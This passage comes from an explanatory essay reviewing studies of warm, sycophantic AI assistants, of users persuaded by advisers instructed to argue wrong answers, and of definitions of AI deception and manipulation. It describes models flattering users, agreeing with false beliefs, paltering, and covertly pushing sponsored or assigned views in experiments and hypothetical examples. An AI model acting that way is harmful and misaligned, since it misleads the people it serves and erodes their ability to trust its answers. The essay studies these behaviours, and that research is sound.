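The abstract's range of +10 to +30 points seems to describe the worse combinations of model and message, and readers who take it as the usual effect of warmth will overestimate that effect. Qwen-32b's increase came close to 30 points when a sad user stated a false belief, but on plain questions only Mistral-Small's exceeded 10. The simple average of the first column is 6.8. The paper's figure of 7.43 comes from a regression that adjusts for the model and the type of question.

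Users' sadness also affected the models differently, which the average doesn't show. It widened the gap in Qwen-32b and both Llamas, but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. So the claim that warm models do worst with sad users doesn't apply to every model, although GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five to start with, still lost accuracy in every column.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning had not damaged them overall. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

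In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with concise, emotionally neutral replies. Across conditions, the error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. If fine-tuning on these conversations raised error rates regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

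Taken at face value, this is more than the second premise requires, because it suggests that a feature that raises trust can also lower accuracy. But the two effects come from separate experiments. Yazan and colleagues varied the tone of the answers and kept their content fixed, and the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had no users to believe or reject the answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in human conversation, where people soften hard truths and tell white lies to avoid conflict. A model that learns from such text may learn evasion along with kindness. Another possible cause is that the people who rate replies during post-training reward warmth over correctness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) casts some doubt on this second explanation. It finds raters' preferences largely appropriate and traces the training pressure towards sycophancy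 to the rubric that the judge of the replies follows.

### Whether warmth is really to blame

The cold models are an imperfect comparison. Cold training improved Llama-70b's accuracy by about 4 to 8 points, which suggests that the terse style itself affected accuracy. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version because cold training was less stable. Qwen-32b offers the clearest comparison because its warm and cold versions were trained with identical settings. Its cold version scored about the same as the original, while its warm version did much worse.

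The Oxford experiments lacked a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added one in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones. In a small DeepSeek model, for instance, training on the original replies lowered accuracy by 27 points on mathematics and 14 on trivia, while training on the warm rewrites lowered it by 23 and 5.

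Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is a mismatch between training and testing, not warmth, because the models were trained on long conversations but tested mostly on single questions. This seriously challenges the Oxford results, particularly for Llama-8b, which was never compared with a cold version. It is less convincing for the larger models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as the Oxford study, and their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so those models may have forgotten more.

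Their sycophancy test could also detect little harm from warmth, because the original Llama model already gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time. This matters because agreement with false beliefs is the Oxford finding most relevant to users being misled.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether better training data could prevent this damage. They built 4,803 examples that matched the skills in their tests, then generated either uniformly warm replies or replies whose tone suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm replies now did little damage to mathematics, trivia or medical knowledge.

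But the paper's conclusion gives little attention to one of these results. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The versions with a varied tone did better in every case. Warmth may not reduce models' knowledge much when developers choose the data carefully, but it still seems to make models less likely to stick to what they know.

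When Shi and colleagues surrounded questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks, honesty improved in all six model versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama's medical accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the question.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) offers more hope that an assistant can be both warm and firm. The researchers rewrote training conversations to make the users blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Four small models trained this way became warmer than the originals and complied with harmful requests less often. However, the tests concerned safety, and general knowledge scores fell slightly, so the study does not yet show that a model can be warm without any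 loss of accuracy.

Using a system prompt to make a model warm has less predictable effects. In the Oxford preprint, a warm prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy on plain questions by about 4 points but raised Llama-70b's by about the same amount. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. A prompt that called for warmth only with emotional content avoided this drop, which suggests that a company could offer a friendly assistant without making it warm on every factual question.

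Differences between models make it hard to generalise to newer ones. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The agreeable personas made some models clearly more sycophantic, but had no clear effect on others or made them less sycophantic. The largest model in the Oxford experiments, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the follow-up studies mostly used small models. These studies don't show how much warmth reduces accuracy in the assistants of late 2026, whose developers can afford more careful training. The results apply more directly to small firms that make companion apps by fine-tuning someone else's model.

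This evidence supports the modest form of the second premise, that friendliness gives users no good reason to expect accuracy. The stronger claim, that friendliness makes answers worse, is true of some models under some kinds of training. Developers can probably avoid this effect, but they have to work at it.

### What friendliness does for users

Users want more from an assistant than accuracy. Someone frightened by a diagnosis may need comfort before they can take in the facts. A patient, friendly assistant might also draw out details like those people left out in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, although the study did not test this. The man with the bad back might mention his blood pressure pills on the third question if the assistant has not made him feel foolish for asking the first two.

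*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked with a model for a month. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Relationship-seeking increased every measure of attachment, and the effect was largest at a moderate level. A fairly affectionate assistant may therefore create more attachment than a very affectionate one.

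Users' distress at the thought of separation grew by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions of the model, and faster with relationship-seeking versions, even as the quality of the relationship they experienced declined. Growing attachment is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is doing someone good. Attachment may also make an assistant's mistakes easier to overlook. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human.

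## Whether users notice when an assistant misleads them

Psychologists who study how we form beliefs from what others tell us tend to be fairly optimistic that people can notice when they are being misled. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. If listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have stopped listening, and communication could not have lasted. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose.

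On this view, people consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. If the same habits work on AI assistants, users should rely less on an assistant that has repeatedly given them bad advice, and false claims should persuade them less often than true ones. Users should also have some ability to tell a mistaken assistant from one that is working against them, since the second calls for much more caution. But Sperber and Mercier developed the theory for people talking to people, so it may not apply to software.

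### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that bear on all of these predictions. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It goes down.) The questions were hard to answer by intuition, and participants got about half of them right.

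Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", in chats of up to five minutes, and answered them again. In the first experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

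The 123 psychology students in this experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, so they could judge the adviser's accuracy. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded over 95% of participants if it had always been right, over 80% if it had been right half the time, and over 61% if it had always been wrong. Participants did learn from the adviser's record, as the optimists would expect, but most were still persuaded by an adviser that had just given four wrong answers in a row.

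Some of these participants might have changed their answer anyway, because the researchers had deliberately picked a fifth question that participants were unsure about. Jones and colleagues assumed that a participant with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, so someone who is certain (*c* = 1) never switches and someone with no idea (*c* = 0) switches half the time. Average confidence on the fifth question was about 0.2, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. Across the three groups, 79% switched, about twice that rate. Even with the always-wrong adviser, 61% switched, which was significantly above chance. The formula is an assumption, though, because no group answered the same question twice without advice.

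### Without feedback

In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the right answers. The adviser's record now made no difference. On the fifth question, advisers that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 88% for those that had been right half the time and 89% for those that had never been right.

People who are unsure may be easy to persuade, so the third experiment, with 420 students, tested answers they were sure of. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also chose at random who got feedback, so any effect of feedback could not come from recruiting different kinds of students, as it could have in the first two experiments. The table shows how often an adviser changed people's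 minds on the final question.

| Participants' view of the final question | Feedback on earlier questions | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The paper's abstract gives only the table's figures from the third experiment. They are lower than those from the first two because people who are confident and correct are harder to sway, but the pattern is the same. People could tell good advisers from bad ones only when they got feedback. The always-wrong adviser's apparent advantage (48% against 38%) is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. Still, an adviser that had been wrong every time talked almost half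 of these participants out of a correct answer they were nearly certain about, when only about 3% would have switched by chance.

Feedback also seems to have made participants easier to mislead. Among those who knew that the adviser had been right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who didn't know. Jones and colleagues did not test this particular difference, and each group had only about 50 people. But it suggests that someone could exploit an assistant's good record by letting it give honest advice until users rely on it and then instructing it to mislead them.

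Some participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named the supposedly correct answer but gave no reasons. Hints changed 17% of minds and conversations changed 42%, so the arguments mattered, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. When participants got feedback, hints also changed more minds if the adviser had a good record (25% against 6%). This suggests that people may have learned to treat the adviser's answer as a useful signal, without necessarily forming a relationship with the adviser.

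### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online (average age 37) and gave each of 263 decision-makers either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Each adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and everyone received feedback.

Over all five questions, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's 65% of the time. When an adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before it had any record, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. A good record may still increase trust in an AI, since an exploratory comparison found that the rate at which its answer prevailed rose from 74% on the first question to 90%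 on the last, after four correct answers. The rate for human advisers with the same record stayed at about 50%.

These human advisers were strangers who had to defend an assigned answer, often without understanding it. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a pharmacist or a friend who knows the subject. The comparison also wasn't blind in practice, since 94% of those who talked with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

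The finding that people can't judge an adviser without feedback rests on students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback. The students had no financial stake in the answers, and five short chats in one sitting don't closely resemble months of using the same assistant. The questions were puzzles with little emotional weight, so people might be more stubborn about politics or their own health. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each chat, so it's unclear how long the changes lasted.

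More importantly, the researchers barred participants from looking anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. This makes the experiments a good test of the third premise, which concerns only what users can tell from the conversation. It also means the percentages overstate how often the same advice would mislead someone who could use a search engine or ask a pharmacist.

### When people do resist

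Participants showed some resistance to false claims. Jones and colleagues looked for a truth advantage, the extent to which arguments for true claims persuade better than arguments for false ones. Across the pooled conversations in which the adviser's record could not have skewed the comparison, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

This advantage depended heavily on what people already believed. Their statistical model puts it at about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident and 17 points for someone who is 90% confident. Most of the effect came from people who were confidently right and became harder to talk round. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so feeling sure is not a very good guide to when to resist. And people mostly ask an assistant about things they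 are unsure of, where the truth had almost no advantage in these experiments. (The experiments on conspiracy theories raise the same issue, with different results.)

The truth itself may also explain less of the advantage than the figures suggest. A language model might argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which is usually the true one. GPT-4.5 also sometimes conceded when a participant challenged a false claim, which accounted for part of the advantage. People can't count on other models to do this, since GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

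Rejecting one false claim also did not make people more careful about the next. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, participants sided with the adviser in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Many had therefore rejected several of the bad adviser's claims by the final question, yet they were no more sceptical of it than others were of the good adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even people who thought an adviser was unreliable did not always reject its claims. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it persuaded 61% of them.

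Earlier research on human advisers was more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people guessed the years of historical events and learned to judge an adviser's quality without feedback. A wildly wrong date, such as 1450 for the US constitution, exposes an adviser's ignorance more clearly than a wrong answer to a question with two possible answers usually does. The new experiments also removed a clue, because the adviser agreed with every participant on half of the first four questions, however much that participant knew. In everyday use, someone who knows a subject will notice that a good assistant agrees with them more often than a bad one does. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well knowledgeable users can judge an assistant.

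A small study of computer security shows both the value and the limits of users' own knowledge. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot. After the chatbot gave sound advice on three tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

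Participants were most suspicious when the chatbot told them to leave the disk unencrypted or disable the automatic screen lock, because this contradicted what they already knew. They generally accepted its advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because it seemed reasonable that one program might catch what another had missed. The study had 15 participants and no comparison group, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common such compliance is. Participants also had no internet access and were instructed to consult the chatbot, so some may have followed its advice out of politeness to the researchers. But the quotation in the title suggests that at least one of them had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

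In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those topics. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire. The adviser was more likely to succeed when it opened the conversation by flattering the participant, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had begun. They did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that a friendly manner makes people more willing to agree.

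### Mistaken, or working against them?

After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the adviser had been wrong, and their estimates followed the truth quite well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0, the half-right adviser 4.6 and the always-wrong adviser 5.6. They were much worse at working out why the adviser had been wrong. They rated it about equally likely that the adviser had made errors and that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the always-wrong adviser, the average ratings were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction. For the half-right adviser, both were 4.9.

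GPT-4.5 could answer these questions correctly but gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. Participants had some reason to suspect this because the consent form had warned them that the study involved deception, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a painkiller at home gets no such warning.

The ratings don't prove that every participant was undecided, because the two questions were separate. Someone who firmly suspected a trick could still say that the adviser had probably made errors. In the third experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more likely to be acting on instructions than the always-right one, so people may faintly suspect that something is wrong. But on average they favoured neither explanation, even after seeing four wrong answers in a row.

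Users who notice bad advice need different precautions depending on what caused it, so it matters how they explain it. If the man with the bad back finds that his assistant's advice about painkillers was wrong and assumes it made a mistake, he may double-check difficult questions about drug interactions but still accept its suggestions about what to buy. That would be sensible if the assistant's errors were random. But if the company had instructed it to favour one manufacturer, the errors would all benefit that manufacturer, and he should doubt the product recommendations in particular. Jones and colleagues worry that users could mistake signs of a conflict of interest for innocent errors in similar cases, such as when a shopping assistant steers customers towards particular products.

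A knowledgeable observer might be better at noticing when an assistant is misleading users. If an assistant normally answers a certain kind of question correctly, a run of wrong answers to such questions is some evidence that somebody has interfered with it. This evidence should become stronger as assistants become more accurate. But few users could use it, because they would have to know both the right answers and how the assistant usually performs.

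These experiments also tested a rather crude kind of misleading. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer, it made outright false statements in 94% of conversations. It is probably harder to spot when someone misleads without saying anything false, for example by naming a particular brand of paracetamol. Two trained raters who coded the transcripts agreed less on which statements were misleading than on any other category. Participants, who were mid-conversation and did not know the right answer, would presumably have found it harder still.

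### Why real advice seldom comes with feedback

Participants who got feedback received it within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt, and it was about the specific advice they had just been given. Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get such feedback on everyday advice.

Users often find out late whether an assistant's advice was good. Someone who follows advice about a pension or a diet may wait years, and will have asked for plenty of other advice in the meantime. The result may also have several possible causes. A job application can fail because the assistant wrote a poor covering letter or because the employer had already chosen someone else. For many questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend, the user never gets a decisive answer.

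The man with the bad back could face most of these problems at once. If the assistant had wrongly recommended ibuprofen, his back would probably have improved anyway. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so he might only discover the rise at his next check-up. He could then easily blame salt or stress rather than a conversation he had three months earlier.

Some advice is tested quickly. A programmer can see right away whether a program runs, and a cook finds out the same evening whether a recipe works. The third premise is weakest for this kind of advice and strongest where results are slow, ambiguous or missing, which includes much of what people ask about health and money. Trust earned on quickly tested tasks may also carry over to advice whose results take longer to appear. For example, a programmer whose assistant has fixed a hundred bugs may be inclined to believe what it says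 about investments, although no experiment described here tested this.

Jones and colleagues compared perfect feedback with none, but most real feedback is somewhere in between. A doctor may contradict the assistant, or a friend may report a bad experience with the same advice. It isn't known how much of this weaker evidence people need before they rely on an assistant less.

### Confident wording, length and citations

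When events don't reveal whether an answer was right, users have to judge it by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. In their experiments, 301 participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test set, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

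Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the models contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their normal explanations did not convey it to readers.

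The researchers then varied how the explanations began, with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People rated answers higher when the wording was more confident, which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They also rated longer explanations higher (about 115 words for GPT-3.5, compared with 34 for the short version), although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves usually accepted the model's answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

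These readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings followed the model's accuracy more closely. But wording and length are easy to change without changing the answer. A company could ask for confident, detailed replies in its system prompt, just as it can ask for warmth. All three models are now old, and these results can't show how well current assistants communicate uncertainty.

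Citations should be a better guide because readers can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links the researchers had picked at random from searches for other people's questions.

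Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The evidence is thin for the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. In the paper's regression, a citation added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but a random one added only about 0.13. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covered answers whose links participants had checked, and it found no significant difference. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. Citations seem to raise trust somewhat, and irrelevant ones less, if at all.

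The study's evidence on checking is more useful. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), even though Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a link to see the web address as checking. By contrast, roughly four in ten chatbot news users say they regularly click through to the stories. The two groups were doing different things, though, and people may care more about checking news than answers to questions they made up for an experiment.

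People who checked a citation in an answer tended to trust that answer less, although they may have checked because they already had doubts. Those who came across an irrelevant link showed no significant drop in trust on the questions that followed, although the researchers had expected them to become warier of the chatbot in general.

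## How error, deception and manipulation differ

Students who had watched an adviser give four wrong answers in a row could not tell whether it was mistaken or acting on somebody's instructions. There are other possibilities, and writers on AI don't always use the same names for them. For example, suppose the man with the bad back asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his lisinopril, and the assistant replies that the combination is perfectly safe. Depending on why it gave that answer, the reply could be an error, "bullshit" in a philosopher's sense of the word, or a deception.

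### Error and indifference to the truth

The reply is an error if it is false but matches what the model has learned. Perhaps the training text included many forum posts by people who took both drugs and felt fine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists the ways language models go wrong, from misattributed quotations to excessive praise, and calls them all hallucinations. The list is a useful reminder that fact-checking has limits, because an answer can present one side of a dispute as a consensus without containing a false sentence. But it mostly sorts answers by their faults, which don't show whether the model had learned something false or had learned to flatter because flattery was rewarded.

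The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves their purpose. An estate agent who calls a street quiet without having been there is bullshitting, even if the street turns out to be quiet.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave models the role of a shopping assistant and compared what each model "believed" with what it told the shopper. The belief, *p*, is the probability the model gives to a statement such as "this phone supports 5G" when it answers a multiple-choice question. The claim, *y*, is 1 if the model tells the shopper that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The Bullshit Index (BI) depends on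 the correlation *r* between the two:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to two statements and 0.1 to two others. If it claims that the likely ones are true and the unlikely ones false, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the reverse, *r* is −1 but the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it claims that one likely and one unlikely statement are true and the other two false, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. The index doesn't measure whether the beliefs are correct, so a model that faithfully reports a mistaken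 belief about ibuprofen scores low.

The index is undefined for a model that answers "yes" to every shopper, although such a model is about as indifferent to the truth as a model can be. The model never claims that anything is false, so μ₀ has no value. It is also debatable whether a probability from a multiple-choice question guides the model when it chats with a customer.

### Paltering and deception

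An assistant can also mislead using only true statements, which is called paltering. It might tell the man that ibuprofen works well for back pain and that millions of people take it, but not mention the risk to his kidneys. Liang and colleagues give the example of an investment adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks.

Liang and colleagues define paltering as requiring an intention to mislead, but they had a language model label the replies, and intention is hard to infer from text. When they asked human raters to spot paltering and three other forms of bullshit, agreement between raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority's verdict is an unreliable standard when raters barely agree. It seems clearer to use "paltering"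 for the misleading effect and to ask separately whether anyone intended it.

Deception requires a purpose, because the deceiver must aim to cause a false belief, either for its own sake or as a means to another aim. This is hard to apply to programs, because people disagree about whether programs have aims. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that refers only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains this definition with a small game.

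The game has a signaller and a target. The signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack a weak signaller and leave a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

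A weak signaller that retreats gives itself away, suffers an attack and gets 1 point. If it defends instead, it passes for strong and gets 2. So the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat, since nine in ten defenders really are strong. The definition of deception then has three steps:

1. **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. The target leaves a weak signaller alone but would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
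2. **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour for the sake of that outcome. To test this, imagine that the outcome was guaranteed and ask whether the agent would then be willing to behave differently. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
3. **Deception.** One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

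Under this definition, a deceiver doesn't have to believe that the statement is false; not believing that it is true is enough. The signaller would defend whether it was strong or weak, so by the definition in step 1 it doesn't believe that it is strong. An assistant that told every shopper "yes, it has that feature" to get a good rating would also meet this condition. Someone who is indifferent to the truth but wants something from the listener can therefore be a deceiver. Other definitions are stricter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false.

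The test for intention also works for the painkiller example, at least as a thought experiment. Suppose the man would have bought the brand whatever the assistant wrote. If the assistant would then have mentioned that the shop's own paracetamol contains the same drug, it recommended the brand to bring about the sale. In the game, the researchers wrote down every reward and could try every alternative. The test is much harder to run on a chat assistant because nobody has a complete list of its rewards.

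### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening someone's reasoning. Deception is one way to do this, and others include playing on guilt or fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

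Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence, which subverts another person's power to decide. In a later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. This account covers an undisclosed payment for a recommendation, but not nagging or guilt trips, because the victim usually knows what is going on. For example, a companion app that told users it would be lonely when they logged off would be pressuring them openly. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment.

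On the trickery view, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle included false beliefs, attention that dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice, and emotions that don't fit the situation. An assistant could manipulate the man in this sense by describing a rare side effect of a rival painkiller at length, even if every detail was correct. Nagging is hard to explain on the trickery view too, and some philosophers have concluded that no single definition will cover everything people call manipulation.

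El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion and manipulation for the outputs of AI systems. Both kinds are likely to change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs do so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. In practice the two are often mixed, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

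Neither definition mentions intention. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, restored it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which describes manipulation as "deliberately" bypassing a person's capacity to reason. A reply that accidentally exploited a bias would therefore count as manipulative under the 2024 definition but not under a literal reading of the 2026 one.

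El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to someone's ability to reason and decide, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still end badly. For example, someone might follow good advice and give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also end well, for instance if an assistant uses invented statistics to frighten a heavy smoker into quitting.

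Carroll and colleagues compare theories of manipulation on four features, which help to show what a given case lacks:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour would increase the reward that the system gets in training. If raters score flattering replies higher, there is a causal path from the reply through the rater's mood to the reward.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective.
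- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off, on some account of how they would otherwise have fared.

An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulative behaviour, since training may be too short for the system to discover it. A system can also arrive at such behaviour by chance, without any incentive, which is one reason for including intent. Harm is the most contentious feature, because people disagree about which changes of mind are bad for someone. Influence itself isn't the problem, since a maths tutor is supposed to choose exercises that change what pupils believe.

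### Two questions that "deliberate or emergent" runs together

People who ask whether a misleading answer was deliberate or emergent may be asking whether a person or organisation intended users to be misled, or whether the model produces the answer because the answer is misleading. One can be true without the other.

A model can give an answer because the answer misleads people, even if the model plans nothing when it answers. Training can strengthen a kind of reply because it misled the people who rated it, much as some butterflies have markings that look like eyes because such markings scared off birds. A model might also give a misleading answer because it worked out during the conversation that a false impression would serve its goal, which would look much more like human deceit.

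| | The model produces the answer because it misleads | The model would produce the answer whether or not it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intends users to be misled** | A shop orders its assistant to convince customers that they have no right to a refund, and the model picks the false claims most likely to work | A manufacturer puts a fake safety study online, and an assistant summarises it accurately |
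| **Nobody intends it** | Raters prefer hearing that a product has the feature they want, and training teaches the model to claim this when it is untrue | A model confuses two drugs with similar names and gives the wrong dose |

In an experiment, researchers can set a model's goal and observe which tactics the model adds. Akbulut and colleagues did this by giving Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as promoting one side of a policy question. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another they named no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Any manipulative tactics in the second condition came from the model, although the researchers still chose the goal and hid it from the participant.

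### Hard cases

Suppose the manufacturer did pay for the mention of its paracetamol, and the product is as good and as cheap as any other. The man gets the right drug, so the outcome does him no harm. But he probably believes that the assistant chose the brand for his sake. If the company hides the payment because customers would trust the recommendation less if they knew, it is deceiving him about the reason for the recommendation, and Susser and colleagues could fairly call this hidden influence. The harmless outcome doesn't settle whether this was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Labelling the brand "sponsored" would remove the deception.

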